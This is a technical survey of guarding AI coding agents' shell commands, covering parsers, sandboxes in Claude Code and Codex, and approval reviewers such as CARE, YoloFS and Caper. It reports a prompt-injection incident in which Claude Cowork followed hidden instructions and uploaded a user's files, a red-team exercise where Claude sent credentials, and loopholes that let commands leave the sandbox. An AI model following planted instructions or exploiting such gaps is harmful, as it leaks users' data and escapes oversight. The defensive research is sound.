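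The correct way to escape data depends on where it will end up, but PHP's magic quotes feature escaped data when it came in. The consultancy thePHP.cc explains that a careful programmer had to detect whether magic quotes were on, undo their escaping, and then escape the data for its real destination. PHP's developers discouraged the feature from version 5.3.0 and removed it in 5.4.0. When planning this, they agreed that nobody should use magic quotes, but PHP's *Request for Comments* on the subject acknowledged that many people did, or had left them on.

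Database-specific escaping and prepared statements replaced magic quotes. With a prepared statement, the program first sends the query with a placeholder, as in the last row of the table. The database parses this query as a search for the rows of `staff` in which `name` equals some value. The program then sends the value, which the database compares with the stored names without parsing it as SQL. Neither O'Brien nor any other text needs escaping, because the value can't change the query's structure.

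Prepared statements have limits. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. Preparing a query gives no protection if the program has already pasted a visitor's text into it. Some client libraries only imitate prepared statements by escaping the values and sending one string, which is still filtering, though by software written for the particular database.

Prepared statements and argument lists work because a programmer fixes the structure of the query or command in advance and only the data varies. An agent writes the structure too, for example when it joins three programs with `|` and saves the output, so there is no template for it to fill in. For tasks it knows in advance, a team can still fix the structure by giving the agent a tool with a few separate parameters, provided that the tool doesn't paste them into a shell command. For everything else,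 the harness has to interpret input it hasn't seen before, as browser filters and network monitors do.

### Filters in browsers and on networks

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into another website's page, and the visitor's browser runs it with that website's authority. In one common form, the attacker puts the script in a link, and the website copies it from the link into the page. From 2010, Google Chrome included a filter against this form, the XSS Auditor. It looked for scripts in the page that also appeared in the request, and assumed that the website had copied them from there.

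Older cross-site scripting (XSS) filters searched a page's text for suspicious patterns before the browser parsed it, so the filter and the browser could disagree about what was a script. *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) described a better design, which Chrome adopted. It placed the check between the browser's HTML parser and its JavaScript engine, so the filter used the browser's own parse of the page.

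This removed the disagreement about parsing, but the filter still could not reliably determine where a script came from. A website may change text before copying it into a page, so that the copy no longer matches the request. A legitimate script may also match by coincidence, or because somebody put its text in a link on purpose. Google removed the XSS Auditor in Chrome 78, released in October 2019. Its engineers said that there were many ways around it, that it broke legitimate sites, and that it let other sites learn something about a page by observing whether the filter reacted.

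The replacements rely on the website, which has the information the browser lacked. Templates escape visitors' text correctly for each place it appears in a page. The website also knows which scripts belong on the page, and Content Security Policy lets it give the browser an allowlist of them. The browser refuses to run any others.

Network intrusion detection has a similar problem that is harder to fix. The detector reads copies of the packets on a network and looks for signs of attack. This works only if the detector interprets the packets as the receiving computer does. Ptacek and Newsham's *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) showed that this fails in two ways. The detector may accept a packet that the receiving computer rejects (insertion), or reject one that the computer accepts (evasion). In either case, the detector and the computer end up with different messages.

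Often the packets alone are not enough to determine how the receiving computer will read them. For example, two fragments of a message may overlap and contain different data in the overlap. Some operating systems kept the earlier data and some the later, so the right reading depended on the receiving computer, which the detector could not inspect. Ptacek and Newsham tested four leading commercial products, found all four vulnerable, and thought the design needed fundamental changes.

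Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed placing a device called a normaliser in the path of the traffic to rewrite ambiguous packets so that only one reading is possible. When fragments overlap, it can pass on a single version of the disputed data to both the detector and the receiving computer. The normaliser does not have to predict how each computer behaves.

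Unlike a network monitor, a harness controls what runs after its check. It can rewrite a command into an unambiguous form, as a normaliser does, or avoid using the shell that would parse the text a second time.

### Changes between check and use

A checker and an interpreter can disagree even when they follow the same rules, if something changes between the check and the execution. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, examined it in tools that allow or refuse a program's system calls, such as Janus, which he had worked on.

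Suppose such a tool lets a program open files only in its project directory. When the program tries to open a file, the tool pauses the program, reads the file's path from its memory and checks that the file is in the project. The tool then lets the request continue, and the operating system reads the path from memory again and looks up the file. Between the check and the lookup, another thread of the program may have changed the path, or another process may have replaced one of the directories in it with a symbolic link to somewhere else. The operating system would then open a different file from the one the tool approved.

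These tools relied on the system carrying out the same request they had checked. Garfinkel found related faults. The tools kept their own record of a program's current directory and open files, which could differ from the operating system's, and they missed indirect ways to reach a file.

Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) proposed a remedy in *Ostia*. A program in their sandbox can't open files, so it asks a separate, trusted process to do so. That process decides whether to allow the request, opens the file and hands the open file over. The check and the opening concern the same file because one process does both. Linux later took another precaution in seccomp, its built-in filter for system calls. A seccomp filter can examine the numbers in a request but not the memory they point to, so it never bases a decision on a path that might change.

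Command rules leave a much longer gap between checking a command and running it. The files that `npm test` depends on can change while an approval prompt goes unanswered for several minutes.

### ShellPlan

ShellPlan, the second half of Li's paper, applies the lessons of these older systems to an agent's commands. It interprets the text once, checks the result and runs that same result, without ever passing the text to a shell.

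ShellPlan first translates a command into a plan, a structured list of the programs to start, their arguments, their input and output files, and the operators that join the programs. It accepts only a strict subset of Bash and refers any command outside it to a person. A checker that misreads part of a line can miss a command there, but ShellPlan can run only the commands in its plan.

ShellPlan then checks each program in the plan. For 20 common utilities, including `ls`, `grep` and some read-only Git subcommands, Li specified the permitted options and how many file names may follow them. ShellPlan refuses any other option, so it doesn't need a list of every dangerous one. Commands that run interpreters such as Python always go to a person for review. Before it starts Git, ShellPlan also checks the repository's Git settings and stops if any are not on its list of safe ones.

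Finally, ShellPlan carries out the plan. It fills in variables and wildcards itself, repeats the check on the completed arguments, and starts each program directly with `execve`, passing the arguments as a list. When a command may write to a file, ShellPlan checks while opening the file that the path still leads to the approved place. Li tested this in 1,000 rounds in which another process kept swapping a directory for a symbolic link during a write. No write landed outside the project, although 741 rounds ended in an error that ShellPlan didn't handle properly.

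Li proves that every program ShellPlan starts is either part of the approved plan or one of a few fixed checks. Another theorem limits which files those programs can write. It assumes that the utilities behave as specified and that the software outside the project is trustworthy. Li tested the first assumption on 1,213 options and found no case where ShellPlan and the real program disagreed about whether an option takes the next word as its value.

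In the security tests, ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 harmful commands. Li also gave ten language models a set of tasks in which following the prompts could cause forbidden effects. These effects occurred in 62 of 90 runs without any check, in 6 of 90 when another language model judged each command, and in none of 90 with ShellPlan, though a true rate of up to about 4% would still be plausible with that many runs. ShellPlan's checks took about a thousandth of a second per task, compared with six seconds for the language model's.

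The paper is a recent preprint by a single author, Li, who designed, built and evaluated ShellPlan. Li fixed the version under test and wrote down the protocol for one set of experiments in advance, which reduces the room for favourable choices. But nobody else has reported a replication, and Li planned to release the code only after a 90-day disclosure period. Li's own reviews of two earlier versions also found 14 security faults, which is another reason for caution.

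### What the stricter reading costs

Some harmless commands fall outside the subset of Bash or the specifications. From a collection of 161 read-only commands, ShellPlan sent 12 (about 7%) for approval. The two existing checkers closest to it in strictness sent 28 and 37. From a simpler collection of 160 everyday development commands, ShellPlan sent none.

ShellPlan did less well on recorded agent sessions. In 48 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, it admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75.2%. In 12 runs by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, it admitted none of 108. Every command in the OpenHands runs began by changing to the project's directory with `cd`, which ShellPlan does not support. `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, accounted for nine in ten of the refusals in both sets. Li could add support for both commands, so the zero is probably temporary.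 But it also shows that ShellPlan's admission rate depends heavily on an agent's habits, and an agent trained on ordinary shells will have many that a new checker's author did not expect.

Li's ten models, six leading and four smaller, also attempted harmless tasks. No person was available to approve commands, so any command that ShellPlan referred to a person failed, and the model had to find another way. Some tasks were deliberately designed to need shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. The table separates these from ordinary development tasks, and some of its figures are calculated from Li's totals.

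| Harmless tasks completed | Six leading models, no check | Six leading models, ShellPlan | Four smaller models, no check | Four smaller models, ShellPlan |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Ordinary development tasks | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Tasks that ask for unsupported features | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| All | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

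With ShellPlan, the smaller models completed 18 tasks instead of 33. Of the 15 tasks lost, 11 were written to provoke a refusal, so the drop overstates what a team would lose in ordinary work. Still, a stronger model could usually rewrite a refused command, while a weaker one often gave up or ran out of turns. In practice, a person could approve some of the refused commands, but would have to answer more prompts.

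ShellPlan replaces Bash, so it also has to behave as Bash does. Its results matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons on the SWE-bench commands. On a separate collection of shell commands, it once printed `test=` where Bash printed `test=hello world`, because it had not connected the input of a nested command. Such a mistake doesn't break the security policy, but an agent could draw a wrong conclusion from the output.

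Li's paper doesn't try to prevent permitted commands from reading private files outside the project, and its limit on which files a command can write doesn't cover programs that run a project's own code, such as `npm` or `make`. When Li's policy also allowed pytest, a program that runs Python tests, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted had effects that a read-only policy forbids. All 44 were test runs, and ShellPlan had interpreted the commands correctly.

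## Limits on files and networks instead of commands

The forbidden effects of those 44 test runs came from the project's own code, so preventing them requires checking what the code does to files and networks while it runs. Operating systems can do this, and both Claude Code and Codex can use these operating system checks to confine shell commands.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force considered computers that people with different security clearances would have to share. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the unsolved problem as a malicious user who could write and run programs on the shared machine. A coding agent can also write and run programs on the machine it uses.

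The panel thought nobody could secure an existing system by adding controls piecemeal. Teams hired to break into such systems had succeeded every time. Anderson noted that even a failed attempt would not have proved a system secure, since the team might have missed a flaw.

The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource against a record of what that program may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". The check has to happen where the access happens, because a program can bypass a check made anywhere else.

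On an ordinary computer, the kernel can enforce limits on files and networks because it is the core of the operating system and carries out every system call. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes the reference monitor as the part of an operating system that authorises requests such as system calls. A reference monitor should be small enough to test completely, and modern kernels are too large for that. Linux, for example, has tens of millions of lines of code. But the kernel is still much better placed to enforce these limits than a harness that has only the command text.

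### How a sandbox confines a command

Suppose a developer using Linux has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, and the agent proposes `npm test`. According to Anthropic, the command then runs as follows:

1. Claude Code determines the limits from its settings. By default, a command can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. It can read almost everything on the computer. The list of permitted network domains starts empty.
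2. Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap, an open-source tool that uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of the file system or the network. In this command's version, everything outside the permitted directories is read-only, and the network has no outside connection.
3. The shell, npm, the test runner and every program they start run inside the same limits.
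4. Web traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each site against the permitted domains.
5. If a test tries to write a file elsewhere, the kernel refuses the system call and returns an error. The harness passes whatever the test runner prints about it to the model.

On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework. The harness supplies a profile of rules, and the kernel applies it to the command and its child processes.

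Codex works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap with the system-call filter seccomp on Linux. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) describes Codex in late 2025 using a different Linux feature, Landlock, to limit file access. By default, commands in Codex's sandbox can write only to the project and temporary directories and have no network access.

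Both products also protect some files inside the writable area. Otherwise, a command confined to the project could edit its Git hooks or the agent's settings, and a program outside the sandbox might later run those hooks or apply those settings. Claude Code blocks writes to its settings files, shell startup files, and the hooks and configuration in `.git`. Codex makes its settings directory and the whole `.git` directory read-only.

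### One refusal for many programs

Suppose the agent is working in `~/shop`, and the developer doesn't want commands to write anywhere else. But several ordinary commands would copy the project's sales report to the developer's home directory. The table compares a deny rule for `cp`, the usual Unix copy command, with the sandbox.

| Command | Program that tries to write | Deny rule `Bash(cp *)` | Sandbox |
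| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `cp sales.csv ~/` | `cp` | Blocks the command | Refuses the write |
| `make publish` | `cp`, started by `make` | No effect | Refuses the write |
| `npm run export` | Node.js, running a project script | No effect | Refuses the write |
| `python export.py` | Python | No effect | Refuses the write |
| `cp sales.csv reports/` | `cp` | Blocks the command | Permits the write |

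In the first four rows, a program makes a system call to create `~/sales.csv`. The kernel rejects the call, typically with the error "Read-only file system" on Linux or "Operation not permitted" on macOS. The developer doesn't need to know what `make publish` does, or that the project has an export script. The sandbox also permits the last command, which the deny rule blocks unnecessarily.

Every command that creates this file needs the kernel to do it, so one check in the kernel is enough. A deny list can't cover all of those commands. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* makes the same point about `kubectl`, `terraform` (a tool for managing cloud servers) and `npm`, which have little in common but are all subject to the same file limits.

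### Closer to the guard door

A sandbox limits access to files and networks regardless of which command led to the attempt. The operating system enforces these limits for as long as the program runs, whereas the harness applies a command rule only once, before the program starts.

Neither safeguard measures danger directly, though. Each only enforces a boundary.

A guard-door circuit stops the machine when it loses its signal, but if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. In ISO's terms, this is a failure to danger. The `failIfUnavailable` setting prevents Claude Code from starting in that case, and Anthropic suggests it for organisations that require the sandbox. On native Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox.

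Codex has a sandbox on Windows. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how it was built, including a network limit that he replaced because it was too weak. His first prototype set environment variables that directed web traffic to a dead address. Most developer tools follow these variables, so their connections failed as intended, but any program could ignore them and connect directly. Wiesen called this protection "advisory". Even harmless programs with their own networking code would have bypassed it by accident.

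Windows Firewall could block the traffic properly, but Wiesen found no way to limit a firewall rule to Codex's commands while they ran under the developer's own account. The final design runs them under a separate account that Codex creates, and the firewall blocks that account's traffic. Setup now requires administrator rights, which the prototype had avoided.

Claude Code also uses environment variables to direct programs to its proxy, but on Linux the command has no other route to the network. A program that ignores the variables therefore can't connect, even to an address the user has permitted. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` fail for this reason. The same mechanism can be unsafe if the operating system leaves other routes open.

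### What sandboxing did to the number of prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic gave no sample size or breakdown by kind of task, and its engineers may work differently from other users.

OpenAI's closest figure is the share of actions that stay inside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual approval mode. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would prompt the user about 14 times in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox's settings.

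These numbers measure convenience. Neither company has published how often its sandbox prevented damage, which would be hard to count because most of the writes a sandbox refuses would have been harmless.

Anthropic calls the sandbox "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does `watchman`, a program that monitors files for changes.

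### Damage inside the project

An agent needs to edit the project, so the sandbox has to let commands delete or overwrite any file there that has no special protection. The harmful version of `make clean` deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which are both inside the project. Codex makes `.git/` read-only, which would save every version the developer had committed, but the command would still delete `src/`, including any uncommitted work. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside `.git`, so the project's history could be lost too.

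OpenAI advises developers to commit frequently so that they can undo an agent's changes in small steps. This is good advice, but the protection again depends on developers making a habit of it.

Limits on files can control what an agent does in a folder as well as which folders it can access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and users choose which of their folders it can reach. Each folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option prevents programs from deleting files, but they can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

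No file limit can distinguish a good edit from a bad one, because both are writes to the same file.

### A permitted address accepts bad requests too

A sandbox needs both file and network limits. A program that can read private files can send them elsewhere if its network access isn't limited, and a program without file limits could alter a part of the system that has network access.

The defaults are loosest for reading files. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of files that hold passwords and keys, so commands can read them unless the user lists those files as off limits. Keeping them private therefore depends mostly on the network limit. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a task that included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 repetitions, Claude sent them 24 times. Anthropic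 concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, since the instructions came from the user and looked routine.

By default, Claude Code's network proxy checks the name of the site but not the encrypted contents of the connection. If an allowed site accepts uploads from anyone, a program can send private data there.

This happened to Claude Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work. An outside researcher placed a file in a user's folder containing hidden instructions and the key to a different Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the uploads because the destination was on its list. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but after the incident it began to regard each entry as permission to use every function the site offers.

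This is the same mistake as allowing a program and expecting it to do only one thing. The fix was also more specific, with a new proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token, so someone else's key no longer works.

Anthropic also found from its incidents that widely used components such as seccomp and the virtual machine software had held up, while the proxy it wrote itself had failed. Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse and test the whole mechanism still applies to each small part a company adds.

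### Remote services and credentials

Suppose a team lets an agent connect to its cloud provider's address so that it can read server logs. The same address also accepts requests to delete a database, and neither the kernel nor a proxy that checks only the domain name can tell these requests apart. The provider accepts or rejects requests based on the agent's credentials, so if they permit the deletion, the agent can delete the database even though the sandbox is working as designed.

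Hiding credentials from a command only partly helps. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real token and have its proxy insert the real one into requests to chosen sites. The command then can't copy or leak the token, but its requests to those sites still have the token's full authority, so it can misuse the token.

A weaker credential directly limits the damage an agent can do. Anthropic notes that it can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Another option is to check what a request would do before allowing it. In the web version of Claude Code, a separate service handles the agent's dealings with GitHub. It confirms, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, and then adds the real credential, which never enters the sandbox. Somebody has to write such checks for each outside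 service.

In Codex's cloud version, setup commands run first and can use the network and any secrets, such as credentials. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

### Exceptions bring back the old problem

Some tools can't work within the limits, so both products have ways to leave the sandbox. These usually depend on command text.

In Claude Code, a user can list commands that run outside the sandbox, using the same patterns as Bash rules. If a line contains several commands, all of them must match, and a script that starts Docker stays in the sandbox even if Docker commands are on the list. A missed match therefore makes a command fail, while the harm comes from patterns that are too broad. A pattern that covers an interpreter or a script in the project lets the agent run its own code outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns about this for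 `docker compose`, which reads its instructions from a file that the agent can edit.

Ordinary allow rules can have a similar effect. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can propose running it again outside. In Manual mode the user normally gets a prompt, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid prompts for a sandboxed command may not expect this. Users can disable these retries or write a rule that always requires a prompt for them.

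Codex's rules for commands outside the sandbox have the same weakness. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always permitted a command that starts another copy of Codex without any sandbox or approvals.

Access to certain services also lets a command get around these limits. Docker's background service runs with high privileges, so a command that can send it requests effectively controls the machine, even if the command itself can't write files outside the project.

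Much of an agent's activity happens outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not the built-in file and web tools, hooks, or MCP servers on the same machine. Permission rules still govern the built-in tools, but the hooks and local servers run with the user's full access. Confining them too requires running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

### Approval and confinement as separate decisions

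OpenAI describes the sandbox as a limit on what Codex can do, and the approval policy as a rule for when Codex must ask for approval. The two settings are independent. Codex can run in a read-only sandbox without ever asking, or it can ask before running most commands and still run them in a sandbox.

It makes sense to decide whether to run a command separately from how much it can reach, because the two decisions depend on different information. The first depends on what the user wants and what the command will probably do, while the second depends on what the command needs and how much damage it could do if approving it was a mistake. People and automated reviewers both approve things they shouldn't. In OpenAI's tests, the agent that reviews actions in the user's place refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic's equivalent catches about 83% of such actions.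 If commands stay confined after approval, a mistaken approval can only do damage within those limits.

When a command fails because it needs one new website, approving it to run outside the sandbox gives it access to that website and everything else the user can reach. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can instead name the sites the command needs. The reviewing model evaluates them along with the command, and approval opens those sites to that command alone. The user can also make one more directory writable for a tool instead of exempting the tool from the sandbox.

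Claude Cowork's first design went further and put the agent itself inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could grant an exception. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent out, while the code it runs stayed inside.

Approval is still useful inside the limits. In Claude Code's "auto-allow" mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, but a rule such as `Bash(git push *)` still triggers one, because a push changes a remote repository. OpenAI's reviewing agent considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so it doesn't review damage an agent does within the sandbox to the project's own files.

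Too many approval requests can also be a sign that the limits are wrong. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises teams that see many harmless requests to adjust the limits, for instance by making one scratch directory writable, before teaching the reviewer to approve them. The remaining requests can then get more attention.

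## Approving a command after observing its effects

A sandbox limits where a command can write, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the user wants a given change inside the project. That judgment can be based on the command's text, a prediction of its effects, or a record of its effects after a trial run.

As before, let e(t, s) be the effect of command text t in state s. Whether that effect is acceptable also depends on the user's request u, so the correct verdict is a function

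v(e(t, s), u)

A judge that reads only text receives t, and sometimes u. A judge that predicts effects also reads part of s, such as a `Makefile`, and estimates e(t, s) from it. A judge that observes effects receives e(t, s) itself, because the harness has already run the command in a place where it can undo the changes.

### Scoring the command's text

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that decides mostly from text. The checker also has the locations of the project and the user's home directory, and it follows symbolic links to find the files a command names. It doesn't receive the user's request or the conversation.

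CARE rewrites a command into a standard form and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. They cover the kind of program and its options (m), the sensitivity of the files it names (p), any match with 139 known dangerous patterns (k), and suspicious structure (g). The total is

0.3m + 0.3p + 0.3k + 0.1g

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Between those scores, it blocks a command if one kind of evidence is strong enough and otherwise sends it to a language model. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a command arranges for a second program to start when the shell exits, which an attacker can use to keep access to a machine. Its program score was 0.60 and its other scores were zero, giving a total of 0.18, so CARE sent it to the model, which blocked it.

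On 549 test commands, CARE blocked 75.91% of the 220 dangerous ones and 0.91% of the 329 harmless ones, taking an average of about 2.3 milliseconds per command. Liu and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous commands, miss 24, and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its blocks would then be mistakes.

The language model had to judge only 23 of the 549 commands, and it reduced false blocks from six to three. It did worse on 600 commands it had written itself in response to harmful prompts. Without any checker, 74.8% of these ran successfully in a test container. CARE's fixed scoring alone cut this to 37.3%, but adding the language model raised it to 52.5%. Liu and colleagues suspect the model was too lenient because it had written the commands.

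### What auto mode's reviewer receives

Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to all users in July. Calls to a fixed list of tools that can't change anything run immediately, as do calls that match the user's narrow allow rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Nearly everything else goes to a reviewing model.

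According to Anthropic, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. It also removes tool outputs, which could contain hostile instructions from a file or web page.

Anthropic instructs auto mode's reviewer to judge an action's real impact rather than its wording. The reviewer can predict the effects of a script the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script's text is in one of the agent's tool calls. If the script came with the repository, its contents reach the agent only as tool output, which the reviewer never sees, so the reviewer has little more to judge by than the command's text and the request.

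The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, it reasons through the case again and can change the verdict. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error counted | Quick answer only | Both stages |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
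| 52 real cases in which the agent went too far | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through because it can only overturn blocks, not add them. The 17% figure is closest to ordinary use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

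In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in an experiment, while testers had refused 13.6% of them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the improvement came from giving the reviewer more information about the machine's state, including the repository's Git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

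The planted commands were clearly dangerous from their text, which favors a reviewer that reads text. A build script with a mistake in it gives such a reviewer much less evidence of a problem.

### Holding file changes back

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that lets commands run before their file changes are judged. It sits between the agent's commands and the real files. The name comes from "YOLO mode", slang for running an agent without approval prompts.

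Suppose a command overwrites `app.js`, deletes `notes.txt` and renames the directory `data` to `archive`. YoloFS writes the new `app.js` to a separate store, marks `notes.txt` as absent, and records that `archive` now leads to the contents of `data`, without copying them. Every program the agent runs sees all three changes, but the real files stay as they were. YoloFS also keeps a journal of the changes.

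After each command, YoloFS adds a snapshot marker to the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can apply them to the real files or discard them.

Staging can't undo a read, because a program that has read a password may already have passed it on. YoloFS therefore pauses a program that tries to open a path the user hasn't decided about, and asks the user to decide. The answer can become a rule that applies to any command that later tries to open that path.

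Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source directory and considered this normal. The changes were only staged, so a user could still have rejected them.

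YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rate was almost the same.

### How Caper decides

Caper, which Wu and colleagues presented in October 2026, gives the judgement to a separate model, which decides before the agent sees any result. The agent works in a container. For each shell command, Caper does the following:

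1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network off and a time limit. A tracing tool records the programs that start, the files they open or change, their attempts to connect, and what they print. Caper holds the output back from the agent.
3. It reduces the trace to a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of files that are likely to hold passwords or keys. For small text files, the report compares the old and new contents. For output and connections, it lists the files the same process had read beforehand, since the data may have come from them.
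4. A language model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If the answer is "block", it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction not to attempt the same operation through another command.

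In one test, the agent ran a script from the repository that was supposed to check the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read the password file `.env`, then tried and failed to connect to outside addresses. The model blocked the command because neither action belonged in a dependency check.

An allowed command runs only once, so the effects the model approves are the ones that remain. For local files, this leaves no gap between checking a command and running it. Rewording a blocked command doesn't help the agent much, because the report shows the same deletion whichever program deletes the file.

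The median full trace of a command was 62.5 kilobytes and the median report only 0.9, so the model reads little extra text. Running, tracing and undoing commands adds about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, and the model takes a median of 3.2 seconds to decide. In the tests, the approving model cost about two and a half times as much per task as the agent, but it would cost nearly as much without the report.

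### Harmful projects and their harmless twins

Wu and colleagues extended Zhong and colleagues' hidden-damage tasks to test whether an approver can distinguish identical commands with different effects. They created 102 harmful projects. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. They packaged the tool in four ways: a readable script, a `Makefile` that calls a script, a longer chain of scripts, and a compiled program without its source code.

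Each harmful project has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code does no damage. In one pair, the user asks the agent to deploy the project to a staging directory by running `./run.sh`. Both scripts create the staging files, but the harmful one also has a line that replaces the contents of `src/app.js` with a comment. Because the twin is harmless by design, any approver that blocks its `./run.sh` has made a false block.

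The agent in every run was GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Safeguard | Harmful outcome | Completed without harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The first two columns of percentages cover the 102 harmful projects. CARE blocked the damaging command in 2.0% of them and auto mode in 3.9%, and each blocked the same command at the same rate in the harmless twins. Their rates of false blocks on this test are low because they blocked almost nothing. Caper blocked the damaging command in 84.3% of the harmful projects.

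In the fairest comparison, a second experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's review in Claude Code with Caper's and kept the same agent and reviewing model. Harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's model, so 62.7% isn't the error rate of the product Anthropic ships.

In the YoloFS evaluation, the agent reversed changes in 66 harmful projects, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 in which it never reversed anything, 33 ended in harm. Wu and colleagues judged the staged files that a user would receive for review, and a careful user could still have discarded them, so the 35.3% measures how often the agent missed the damage.

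Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the test, and ran each system once per task. The 102 harmful projects are variations on 13 small originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 102 unrelated projects would. Caper's 1.0% counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 projects, and since only 102 are harmful, it must have blocked some other command in a few of the harmless twins. Still, the gap between Caper and the approvers that read text is far too large to be due to chance.

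### Predicted and observed effects

Caper's approver has a capable model and a record of effects. To separate their contributions, Wu and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its input.

| What the model received | Harmful outcome | Harmless twins blocked |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The command and the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The command, the conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
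| The command, the conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna predicted each command's effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. Harmful outcomes were about as rare with these predictions as with observation, and the difference between four and eight projects in 102 could easily be chance. But the model stopped 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had predictions, compared with 1.0% when it had the observed effects.

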